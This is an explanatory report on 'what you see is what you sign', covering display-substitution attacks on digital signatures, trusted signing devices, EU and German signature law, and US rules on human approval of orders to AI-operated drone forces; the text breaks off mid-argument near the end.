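# What You See Is What You Sign: trusted displays for approving military orders

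## What a signer sees and what the key signs

"What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is the requirement that a digital signature cover exactly what the signer saw on the screen, and that the signed text mean the same to whoever relies on it later. Engineers developed the idea for electronic documents, smart cards and payments, and makers of cryptocurrency wallets now pursue it. Armed forces could apply it to orders. An official who must approve an operation by drones or other AI-operated forces would read the order on a protected screen and sign it there, and the software commanding those forces would reject any order without a valid signature. The signature could be genuine even if the approval behind it meant little.

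### How a computer makes and checks a signature

A digital signature is a string of bits that a computer calculates from a file and a secret number. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure for US federal agencies (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce). Each signer first obtains a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key stays secret with its owner. The public key can go to anyone, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. Signing then usually goes like this:

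1. The signer's software takes the file, which is a sequence of ones and zeros whatever it looks like on a screen.
2. A hash function condenses that sequence into a short value of fixed length, the digest or hash. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the digest is 256 bits long whether the file holds one line or a thousand pages.
3. A signing algorithm combines the digest with the private key. The output is the signature.
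4. The recipient gets the file and the signature, computes the digest of the file afresh, and runs a verification algorithm on the digest, the signature and the signer's public key. The result is either valid or invalid.

Let M be the file, H the hash function, SK the private key and PK the public key. The signature is s = Sign(SK, H(M)). A recipient with a file M′ computes Verify(PK, H(M′), s), which in practice succeeds only if H(M′) equals H(M).

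The scheme therefore depends heavily on the hash function. It must be infeasible to find a file that matches a given digest, or any two files that share a digest. *Signature Stripping* (McCullagh, Caelli and Little, 2001) describes a failure of the second property. The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin attacked MD4, an early hash function, and produced two contracts with the same digest that differed only in the sum payable, which was $176,495 in the first and $276,495 in the second. A signature on the first was therefore also valid for the second. With a sound hash function, changing a single character produces a different digest and the check fails.

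EdDSA, one of the three techniques in the 2023 standard, takes the message itself as input instead of a digest computed beforehand. NIST does not expect any of the three to resist a large quantum computer, and has since specified further algorithms such as ML-DSA. All of these algorithms use a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature.

A valid result shows that the file has not changed since somebody with the private key signed it, but does not identify that person. NIST points out that anyone can generate a working key pair, sign a message and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted body links a public key to a named owner. NIST also cautions that a product can conform to the standard and still be part of an insecure system.

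### The screen shows one rendering of the bits

None of the four steps requires a person to read anything. The software handles the bits, the private key operates on the digest, and the signer looks at a screen that different software has filled. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong" because people never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. Their model splits a signing system into a document presenter, which turns the bit string into letters and images, and a signature creation device, which does the signing. The designer must first make sure that both receive the same bit string. Even then, what appears on the screen depends on how the presenter interprets the bits, and the recipient will read the file through a different presenter.

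An attacker can show the signer one file and send the key another. In *Personal Security Environment on Palm PDA*, Freudenthal, Heiberg and Willemson describe malicious software that alters a document after the user has read it and before the key signs it. The attacker doesn't need to steal the key to get a valid signature on a document the user has never seen. They add that because such attacks are possible, a signer can also disown a genuine signature by calling it a forgery and blaming the computer. An official could disown an order that went badly in the same way.

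*Smart Cards in Hostile Environments*, by Gobioff, Smith and colleagues, describes a shop-counter version of the problem. A smart card, a small computer the size of a bank card, has no screen, so the customer depends on the merchant's terminal. A dishonest merchant's terminal can display $10 for a watch battery while requesting $1,000 from the card, the price of a gold watch. The customer approves the $10 and the card pays $1,000. The paper concludes that this can't be prevented unless the customer has some way to learn the amount the card received. It also considers having customers do the cryptography in their heads, but concludes that most people could not.

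A signer and a later reader can also see different things when nobody swaps any files. Freudenthal and colleagues imagine a web page whose source code contains a comment giving the signer's house to one John Smith. A browser hides the comment and a plain text editor displays it, though both open the same bits. Someone who signs after reading the page in a browser has also validly signed the comment, and John Smith could argue in court that the signer had the chance to read it. *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, by Alsaid and Mitchell, covers documents whose content changes by itself, so that a later reader may see something different from what the signer saw even though the signature still verifies.

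### Why paper did not raise the problem

A person who signs on paper reads the same document they sign. McCullagh and colleagues describe the sheet, its contents and the ink signature as one composite physical object. The signer needs no software to read the text, and the other party later reads the same marks on the same sheet. Removing the signature usually means cutting the paper, which leaves a trace. A digital signature is a separate string of bits that anyone can detach without trace, so McCullagh and colleagues compare it to something held on by a paper clip.

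Freudenthal and colleagues point out that a digital signature has an advantage over ink, because it has a very tight mathematical tie to the text. A handwritten signature is tied to the text only by being on the same sheet, though the muscles of the hand tie it closely to the signer. A digital signature's tie to the signer rests on the assumption that nobody else can use the private key.

A signature on paper doesn't prove that the signer read the document. McCullagh and colleagues note that people are generally bound by what they sign even if they haven't read it, unless there was something like fraud or undue influence. That is workable in contract law. But a rule that a human must approve the use of weapons presumably exists so that somebody thinks about the decision, and signing an order without reading it would defeat that purpose.

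Researchers worked on the display problem well before it had a name. Freudenthal and colleagues trace the portable signing device to Davies's *Use of the 'Signature Token' to Create a Negotiable Document* (1983), which proposed a device that would look like a calculator. The user would type in the account numbers and amounts, and the device would generate the transaction and sign it. In 1996 Gobioff and colleagues asked how the owner of a device with a private key could make sure it signed only the document the owner had approved.

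The term WYSIWYS dates from Landrock and Pedersen's article *WYSIWYS?* (1998). Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the two men, the company's founder and its chief technology officer, with coining it. The company, which sells signing software, describes WYSIWYS as the ability to demonstrate that what the signer reads on the screen is authentic, and that the signer can sign only a document free of tampering. This description covers only the signer's side. Lioy and colleagues objected that legal settings also involve what the recipient sees, and that the field still lacked a clear definition. Scheibelhofer, in *What You See Is What You Sign*, also considered the recipient, and designed a trustworthy display for both signing and verifying documents in XML, a common format for structured data.

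### Signing devices, blind signing and shared approval

Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, call signing on ordinary computers untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to assess whether a general-purpose machine is intact. One common response is to move the sensitive parts of the process into separate hardware.

A *signing device* is hardware that holds the private key and produces signatures. A smart card, for example, can keep the key inside it, which makes the key hard to steal, but the card alone doesn't show its owner what it signs. A *trusted display* shows the owner this on a screen that only the signing device or other protected hardware controls, so the ordinary computer cannot change what appears. "Trusted" has a narrow sense here. Gobioff and colleagues call a message trusted if its recipient can be confident that it is recent, intact and from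 the right source, so a trusted order could still rest on bad intelligence.

*Blind signing* means signing data that the signer cannot read, such as a digest or raw machine code. Freudenthal and colleagues write that smart cards "blindly sign" any data the computer sends them. A person signs blindly when a device displays a SHA-256 digest as 64 hexadecimal characters and the person approves it. Even if the characters are correct, the person has no practical way to tell which order they stand for. A "blind signature" is a different technique, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised for untraceable payments and which the patent *Blind signature systems* (1985) covers. It deliberately hides the message from the signer to protect privacy.

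*Threshold approval* requires a set number of approvers, such as three of five, to sign an order before it is valid. A thief with one stolen key, or one official acting alone, cannot produce a valid order. The scheme gives less protection against a false display. If all five approvers read their orders through the same compromised software, three honest and careful people can each sign the same substituted order. Their valid signatures prove that three keys were used, but not what the approvers saw on their screens.

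### An invented order and four conditions

The invented order below is much simpler than a real one would be, but it helps show what a signature would have to achieve.

| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Force | Twelve armed drones |
| Area | A bounded area on the map |
| Time | 06:00 to 09:00 UTC |
| Permitted targets | Radar vehicles, and no other class |
| Munitions | At most eight |
| Recall | A named authority who can call the drones back |

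The approver, the official whose signature the order needs, would read something like this table. The executing system, which is the AI-operated force or the software that commands it, would probably receive coordinates, two timestamps and a code number for the class of target. The key signs the bits that system receives. The signature means what people would expect only if four things hold.

- **The key signs what the screen showed.** Suppose malicious software changes eight munitions to eighty on the way from the screen to the key. The executing system would find the signature valid, because the key did sign an order for eighty.

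- **The text means the same to the approver and to the executing system.** "At most eight munitions" could be a limit for the whole force or for each drone, and on the latter reading the order permits ninety-six. "Radar vehicles" might bring air-defence radars to the approver's mind, while the software's target class also takes in a lorry with a weather radar. No attacker is necessary for either mistake.

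- **The approver takes it in.** The screen may show the correct area, and an official who has signed twenty similar orders that night may still fail to notice that the boundary now runs through a town. The signature would look the same as one that followed an hour of careful study.

- **The force then acts accordingly.** Cryptomathic's *A Full Breakdown of What You See Is What You Sign (WYSIWYS)* divides a signing process into five steps: somebody prepares the document, the signatory reads it, approves it and signs it, and then the business carries out its terms. The company treats the first and last steps as the customer's affair. That is reasonable for a bank transfer, where the signed text fixes the amount and the account and leaves little to decide. The twelve drones would have three hours in which to choose which vehicles to strike, in what sequence, and whether to strike at all. The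 signature covers the order and none of those later choices.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a force could carry out an order exactly as written even though its approver had barely glanced at it.

People disagree about what a trusted display can secure. Supporters of a secure signing device with its own screen argue that hardware can protect the match between what the screen shows and what the key signs, and that without this match the approver is signing blind. Others want orders written in a language that allows only one reading, because the executing system must still settle the meaning of an ambiguous order even when the display shows it accurately. Another proposal is for the approver to sign limits, such as an area or a time window, which the display would show and a separate mechanism would enforce during execution. Sceptics accept that a display can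 be faithful but deny that this makes the approval meaningful, because the official may still not understand the order and the forces may still have most of the decisions left to make.

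## What military rules now require when an order is approved

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a screen that trained operators can readily understand. It does not require anyone to sign an order, and nothing in it ties what a person read to the data that a weapon received. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Some other military procedures come closer to WYSIWYS, but they serve different purposes, such as moving files between networks or authenticating nuclear orders.

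### What Directive 3000.09 demands of the screen

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and the rule doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons subject to testing and review.

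Other governments use equally broad wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons. An official could meet any of these standards by reading an order on paper, on an ordinary laptop or on a trusted display.

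The directive is more specific about the operator's controls. The interface must be readily understandable to people trained on it, so that they can make informed decisions about targets. For example, it might show which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console could meet all these requirements in testing, but if an attacker later altered its software, it could show the operator a limit of eight munitions while sending the drones a limit of eighty.

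Other parts of the directive offer some support for a trusted display. Hardware and software must have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. The glossary lists faulty human-machine interaction, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure, and a false display could involve all three. Designers must also use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and a store of signed orders would help an auditor. The directive leaves designers to decide whether these provisions call for a protected screen. European law on electronic signatures goes a little further, because it requires that a certified signing device not prevent the signer from seeing the data before signing.

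The directive's interface rule is also written for operators, defined as people who operate a platform or weapon system, but the official who approves the twelve-drone order might be in a distant headquarters with only a staff summary to read. The directive does require people who "authorize the use of" these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Commanders must also have training and doctrine that explain what the system can and cannot do. None of these provisions specifies what the authorizing official must see before giving the order.

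### Bounds of time and area

The provision closest to the invented order requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone still following a radar vehicle at 09:00 would therefore have to do one or the other.

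The directive's standard is what the commander intended, which may differ from what the commander signed. The directive would favour the commander's meaning of the ambiguous limit of eight munitions, but it provides no method for recording that meaning or passing it intact to the drones. A signed order with explicit bounds would be one way to record it, and investigators could later compare the order with what the drones did.

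### Approving a weapon and approving an order

The approval that the directive requires from senior officials is for a weapon system. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. There is a second review before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

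The invented order would probably need drones that had passed this review. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. "Radar vehicles" is also a class of target, so drones that search an area and choose which radar vehicles to attack would be autonomous weapons. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, mainly those that defend bases, vehicles or vessels under an operator's supervision and those that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Armed drones that search for radar vehicles fit none of these exemptions.

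Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, and that a system is in place to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use. They must review the weapon again if the algorithms, missions, environments or target sets change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, lists a provision that would require the department to report each waiver to the congressional defense committees within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration.

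Reviewers decide whether this kind of drone is fit to receive orders like the one for 06:00, but they never see that particular order. Once a drone has passed review, its users must stay within what the reviewers approved.

The directive less clearly covers the software that commands the drones. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities, so a planning program that receives a signed order and distributes targets among the drones might fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the AI-assisted "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive's rules on interfaces and testing would apply to the software that checks the signature.

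### A directive under revision

The wording described so far dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions and said that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". It is unclear whether the department has since finished the update, and a new text could change any of the provisions above.

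The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as the designated succession of individuals through whom authority, direction and control pass. A signature scheme could help by showing which of those individuals authorized an order. The memorandum also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action, but this concerns what happens after approval. The published text has no rule on signing orders or on what an approver must see. However, it announces a classified annex, and the directive refers to separate instructions on cybersecurity and anti-tamper protection, so a more detailed rule could exist outside these two documents.

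Some in Congress fear that the revision will weaken safeguards. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against shortening tests or reducing the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an attempt to put some of the rules into law. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the Senate bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like in practice. The bill also hasn't passed. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), by 17 November the House had approved its own defence authorization bill by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its version since a failed procedural vote in July. Both bills would expire on 3 January 2027.

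NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions. Its new chapter on the future envisions systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, since the chapter describes a possible future and the official described the present. A trusted display assumes that an order waits for a signature, but there may be no order to sign if AI starts the action and a person only watches.

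Written rules are also not always followed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive. Still, the office that teaches them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. A rule about approval screens would also need people to check the screens.

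### Reliable human review

The closest military counterpart to WYSIWYS is a procedure for moving files between networks. Armed forces keep secret and unclassified information on separate networks, and staff sometimes need to send a file from the secret network to the unclassified one. In US practice, a person examines the file and confirms that everything in it may leave, a step called *reliable human review*. The reviewer has the same problem as a signer, because both vouch for a sequence of bits after looking at a screen.

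The reviewer therefore has to see everything that will cross, including anything an ordinary program would leave off the screen. Office documents made this hard, because a careful person could read every visible page and still release a secret hidden in the file. A word-processor file can keep deleted passages as tracked changes, along with comments and the names of earlier authors. A chart pasted into a slide may include the whole spreadsheet behind it. Cropping a photograph can hide part of the image without removing it, and a black rectangle over a paragraph may leave the words underneath intact.

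One usual remedy is to run software that searches the file for hidden content and displays or removes it. The other is to convert the document into something simpler, such as plain text or a flat image, before the review. The converted file must then be the one sent, because the original still contains whatever the conversion left out. Some systems also have the reviewer sign the file. A guard, a device that controls traffic between the two networks, then checks the signature and blocks any file that changed after the review.

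Much of this could apply to an order to drones. The order could use a short, simple format with no room for comments or embedded objects, and the executing system could reject any field that the display had not shown. But the approver's task would still be harder than the reviewer's. A reviewer can often tell whether a file contains anything that must stay secret by reading it, while an approver has to judge what the order will cause, which depends on the terrain, the people in the area and the behaviour of the drones.

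### Formal messages and NATO labels

In the armed forces, a formal message commits a whole command, unlike an e-mail between two officers. One person drafts it, then a releasing officer with authority to speak for the command reads it and approves its transmission. Military messaging systems can add a digital signature, but the key may belong to the command. In that case the signature identifies the command, and only the system's records can show which officer approved the message.

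This division of labour would suit orders to AI-operated forces, because it separates the person who prepares the text from the person who is accountable for it. It doesn't protect the releasing officer from a compromised workstation, which could swap the text before the key signs it.

NATO has standards for the narrower problem of keeping a security label attached to the right data. STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, which includes information such as the data's classification and who may receive it. STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind that label to a file or message. With a cryptographic binding, a signature covers both the label and a digest of the data, so the signature check fails if either the label or the data changes. A guard can then rely on the label when allowing or blocking the file.

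Engineers could use the same method to bind an order to an image of the approval screen. The signature would cover a digest of each, and an investigator could later compare the two. The image would have to come from the trusted display. Otherwise, a compromised computer could attach a picture of the correct order to a false one, and the approver's valid signature would cover both.

### How crews authenticate a nuclear order

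Nuclear forces have the most developed procedures for proving that an order is genuine. The details are secret, but the outline of the US system is public. The president, who has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, carries a card with identification codes. Officers at a military command centre use a code from the card to confirm that they are speaking to the president. They then send the order to the forces as an emergency action message, which is short, coded and in a fixed format.

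The message can be short because planners have prepared the options in advance. It identifies one of them, and the forces already hold the documents and target data that describe the attack. This removes much of the ambiguity of ordinary prose. Some engineers propose structured languages for other orders for the same reason.

The crews that receive the message check its authentication code against sealed codes they keep in a safe. Two people must do this together, and neither can open the safe or launch alone. In the land-based missile force, a launch normally also requires a second crew at another site to act. Like threshold approval, these arrangements keep one person from acting alone. But the crews verify only that the order is authentic and in the correct form. They do not reconsider whether the attack is wise, and they need not know the targets.

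The codes are therefore good evidence of who gave the order, but not of what that person understood. A president must absorb a briefing, perhaps within minutes, and choose an option whose consequences are set out in documents that few people have read in full. The officers who encode the decision must also hear it correctly. If the president confused two options and named the wrong one, the identification code would still be right, the message would be correctly formatted, and both members of every crew would find that it matched the codes in the safe.

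## The case for a secure signing device with its own screen

Crews who receive a nuclear order can use its codes to confirm who gave it, but not to tell what that person had read. Supporters of a secure signing device think it could close much of that gap for orders to AI-operated forces, because a single piece of protected hardware would hold, display and sign the order. An approver who read "at most eight munitions" on the device's screen and pressed its button would have signed a limit of eight, even if the computer next to it was running malicious software.

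The best argument for a secure signing device with its own screen is that the other safeguards depend on it. Neither a more precise language for orders nor more time to read them helps an approver whose screen shows a different order from the one the key will sign. A signed limit on the area of an attack is little use if the approver saw a different area.

Supporters of the device also argue that the problem is small enough to solve. Engineers can specify, build and test a device that displays and signs the same few hundred bytes, although nobody knows how to guarantee that an official understands the order. An ordinary computer runs millions of lines of code from many suppliers, and a flaw in almost any of it might let an attacker change what the screen shows. The device needs only enough software to read one format, draw text and calculate a signature, so inspectors have far less to check.

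The device would also help settle who is to blame when a signer claims that the computer swapped the document. *What You See is What Gets Signed*, an early design for signing contracts, also tries to prevent disputes over who used the key. It manages keys so that their owners can't give them away by accident or because a "malicious expert" tricked them. An approver with such a device would find it harder to disown an order that went badly, and an approver who was framed would have better evidence of innocence.

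### What European law requires of the device

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 1999/93/EC on a Community framework for electronic signatures* (1999) gave some electronic signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones. To qualify, a signature had to come from a "secure signature-creation device" that met the conditions in Annex III. Most of those conditions concern the key, which must stay secret and which the owner must be able to keep others from using. Point 2 adds that the device must not alter the data to be signed or "prevent such data from being presented ...".

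This wording forbids the device from preventing the data from being displayed, but does not require it to provide a display. A smart card without a screen complies, because it doesn't stop a computer from showing the document. The annex does not specify who must present the data or on what kind of screen, and it sets no test of the screen's accuracy. Recital 15 supports this reading, since it states that the annex does not cover the whole system in which the device operates. A device that accepts only a hash probably complies too, even though nobody can recover a document from its hash, because the computer that calculated the hash still has the document and can display it.

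The directive addresses accurate displays most clearly in Annex IV, which covers the verifier, the person who later checks a signature. The annex recommends, but does not require, that the data used in the check match the data on the verifier's screen and that the verifier be able to determine what the signed data contain. The directive gives the signer no equivalent protection.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 on electronic identification and trust services* (2014), known as eIDAS, replaced the directive. Its Annex II, *Requirements for qualified electronic signature creation devices*, repeats the sentence almost word for word. The EU amended the regulation in 2024. Better Regulation, a legal information service, publishes the amended text, which still contains the sentence but marks the next two points as deleted. Those points dealt with remote signing,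 in which a company holds keys on behalf of signers. Cryptomathic's *eIDAS* describes a remote signing service in which a server manages the keys and the user reads the document in a viewer inside a web browser. The company calls the viewer trusted, but the browser runs on the user's ordinary computer, so the viewer is not a trusted display in the sense that supporters of a separate device mean.

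German law dealt with the display separately. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über Rahmenbedingungen für elektronische Signaturen* (2001), Germany's signature act, distinguished the unit that stores and applies the key from "signature application components", which feed data into the signing process or check signatures and show the results. The technical rules under the 1997 act it replaced already required that signers be able to determine clearly which data the signature would cover and, where necessary, recognise their content. The equipment had to give a clear indication before it produced a signature, and users had to be able to notice if anyone had changed the equipment in a way that affected security. The 2001 act kept much of this but only recommended that owners of keys use such components or take other suitable precautions. Germany repealed the act in 2017, when eIDAS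 already applied.

In the early 2000s, a workshop of the European standards body CEN produced CWA 14170, a specification for signing applications that covers the software around the device. It treats the document viewer as part of the signing system and includes a warning to the signer if the viewer can't present the document properly. This fills some of the gap in Annex III, but a workshop agreement is not a law, and a viewer that follows it may still run on an ordinary computer.

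European payment law is stricter than Annex II. Since September 2019, banks have generally had to follow a rule called dynamic linking when a customer makes an electronic payment remotely. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code must become invalid. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Annex II imposes no such duty to display details and tie the approval to them. The rule doesn't require a separate device, and many banks use an app on the customer's phone. It is also easier to apply to a payment than to a military order, because a payment has only two main details.

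### A certified card that receives only a hash

Estonia's identity card is a certified signing device, and its signatures have the same legal force as handwritten ones. The state issued the first electronic cards in 2002, and their holders had made more than 600 million signatures by 2021. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* (Veromann, 2021) examines how websites request these signatures.

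Suppose a customer confirms a bank transfer. The bank's website gets the customer's certificate through a browser extension. It then prepares the document, calculates a hash, and sends only the hash to the extension. A window opens for the customer to enter their PIN. The customer's card signs the hash, and the bank attaches the signature to the document.

The window shows none of the document's contents. The programming interface has a field for a short message about the signature, but the extension's code ignores it. Some sites, such as the signing service Dokobit, display the document in the browser, but the customer cannot confirm that the hash belongs to the file on the page. Banks often don't let customers download the signed file afterwards. A dishonest website could therefore obtain a valid signature on a document of its choice. The card would still comply with the rule on displaying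 documents, because it altered nothing and didn't stop anyone from showing the document.

An armed force could buy a fully certified signing card and consider it secure, even though the official using it could not check what they were signing. This would happen if the command system sent the card only a hash of each order, because the official cannot read the order from its hash.

Veromann built two remedies. The first suits bank transfers. The website sends the text itself, and the extension displays it in the PIN window, prepares the data for signature and calculates the hash. The window shows about 500 characters at once, and the text can run to more than 8,000. The second suits contracts. The website sends a package of files to DigiDoc4, the state's desktop signing program, where the user can open each file before signing, though Veromann concedes that people may sign without opening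 any.

Both remedies move the calculation of the hash from the website to the user's own computer, so a dishonest website could no longer swap the document unnoticed. The website would have to check what came back, because a user could, for example, add a statement to the signed data that they did not agree to it. The executing system would need a similar check so that nobody could add an extra field to an order. Neither remedy protects against malicious software on the user's computer, because that computer still draws the window.

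### Designs that connect the screen to the key

German banks have used card readers with their own screen and keypad to confirm transfers, so customers don't have to rely on the computer's display. The customer enters a transfer on the bank's website, which passes the details to the reader, for example as a flickering pattern. The reader shows the amount and the recipient's account. If the customer presses OK, the bank card calculates a short code from those details and a secret key, and the customer types the code into the website. The bank does the same calculation and compares the results. Software on the computer could change the account number, but then either the reader would show the wrong account or the codes would not match. The code is not a digital signature, because the bank also holds the secret key, but the reader's screen, like a signing device's, lets the user check what they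 are approving.

A small reader can't show a contract. Inventors at Hewlett-Packard therefore proposed to secure the ordinary monitor. Proudler, Balacheff and colleagues (2007), in *System for providing a trustworthy user interface*, describe a patent for a tamper-resistant chip that replaces the computer's normal display controller. It signs a picture of the document:

1. The user opens the document in an ordinary program and asks to sign it. Neither the program nor the request has to be secure.
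2. The controller freezes that part of the screen. It ignores any instruction to redraw it, and the computer's main processor has no access to the memory that holds the image.
3. The controller and the user's smart card authenticate each other by signing fresh random numbers, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old exchange.
4. The card sends the controller a picture that the user chose earlier, such as a photograph of the user. The controller puts copies of it in a frame around the document. Other software should not have this picture, so the frame is evidence that the controller is in charge of the screen.
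5. A message asks whether to continue. The user has ten seconds to press a switch with a direct connection to the controller.
6. The controller calculates a digest of the pixels and signs it. The card checks the controller's signature and then signs the digest with the user's key.
7. The controller produces a signed summary with the date and time, the number of images, and the size and position of each on the screen.

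Step 6 is the main difference from the Estonian system. The Estonian card signs any hash that arrives with the right PIN, while this card signs a document only when the display controller confirms it. This check is needed because a screen doesn't help if other software can bypass it to reach the key.

A signed picture is good evidence of what was on the screen, but a machine can't easily act on it. Kubbilun, Gajek and colleagues (2005), in *Trustworthy Verification and Visualisation of Multiple XML-Signatures*, call signed images impractical because they are hard to edit or process. The drones need coordinates and times as data. Software could recover the text from the picture, but Proudler and colleagues rule out signing the recovered text because it may contain mistakes. It makes more sense for the device to sign the data fields and draw its screen from them. The approver then relies on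 the software that turns the fields into text, and a bug there could mislead the approver even if the hardware were perfect.

Josang and Alfayyadh avoided part of this difficulty by limiting what a document can contain. Their method works directly only on documents in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation marks. ASCII has a fixed code for each character and no fonts, hidden layers or scripts, so the way software displays the text can vary little. Anything more elaborate would need a special language to define the layout. The drone order's limits on time, targets and munitions would fit into plain text, but a map of the area would not.

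Google brought a version of this idea to some phones in 2018 with Android 9's Protected Confirmation. An app passes a short statement to a protected part of the phone, which takes over the screen and displays it. The user confirms with a physical button, and the phone signs the statement with a key that it can use only for confirmed statements. A bank or other recipient can check that the key has this restriction. However, the app can also include extra data, such as a transaction number, that the phone signs but doesn't show. In a military order, this data could hide a change, so the executing system should refuse to take instructions from that data.

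Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, are probably the best-known signing devices with screens. For a simple payment, the wallet reads the transaction from the computer, then extracts and displays the recipient's address, the amount and the fee. If these match what the owner intended, the owner presses a button and the wallet signs that same transaction. This works well because the wallet's software can interpret a simple payment completely. A transaction that calls a program on the blockchain is harder to interpret, and a wallet without a suitable descriptor may show only a hash or raw code.

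### What the device must do with the drone order

The order for twelve drones would take up a few hundred bytes as structured data. Between receiving those bytes and signing them, the device would have to do the following:

1. Receive the order from the staff's computer through a connection that accepts only orders in the agreed format, and verify the signature of whoever prepared it.
2. Reject the order if a field is missing, duplicated or unfamiliar, or if it lacks a unique number and an expiry time. The device can't explain an unfamiliar field to the approver, so it should not sign one. The number and expiry time prevent someone from sending the same order again the next day.
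3. Copy the order into protected memory and use only that copy from then on. Otherwise an attacker could change the order after the approver had read it but before the device calculated the digest.
4. Turn every field into text. If the order contains a code for a class of target, the device should look it up in its own stored table and show "radar vehicles".
5. Display the result on its own screen, and keep the approval button inactive until the approver has reached the end.
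6. Identify the approver, for example with a PIN on the device's own keypad, and accept approval only from its own button.
7. Calculate the digest of the protected copy, sign it, and return the order with the signature. The device should also keep a record of what it displayed and when.

The fourth step is the hardest, mainly because of the area. The drones need the boundary as a list of coordinates, but few people could tell from the list whether a town lies inside the boundary. The device would have to draw the boundary on a map. The map would have to be in protected storage too, because an attacker who could move the town on the map could mislead the signer without changing the order.

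The executing system should accept only signatures from keys inside approved devices, and it should act only on the fields that the signature covers. If it also accepts orders signed with an ordinary smart card, an attacker will avoid the device.

Separate devices would also make threshold approval more useful, because an attacker would have to defeat several devices instead of one shared program. Proudler and colleagues let a second signer either view and confirm every page or "rubber stamp" the first signature without necessarily looking at the document. Their system records which pages the second signer viewed and confirmed. A similar record would show whether three approvers had each displayed the order or two had just endorsed the first signature.

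### A 6,000-word order on a small screen

Operations orders can run to many pages. An approver who reads 240 words a minute needs 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word order. If the mission starts at 06:00, the order must reach the approver by 05:35, and that leaves no time to question the staff or reread a difficult passage.

The size of the screen makes this worse. At about six characters a word, including spaces, the order has 36,000 characters. A hand-sized device that shows 200 characters at a time would need 180 screens, and the approver would have about eight seconds for each. To compare a restriction on screen 150 with the target list on screen 20, the approver would have to scroll back through 130 screens. Veromann's text window can hold only about 8,000 characters, less than a quarter of the order.

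The device could display a hash of the order instead, but that would be blind signing again. The supporters have better answers.

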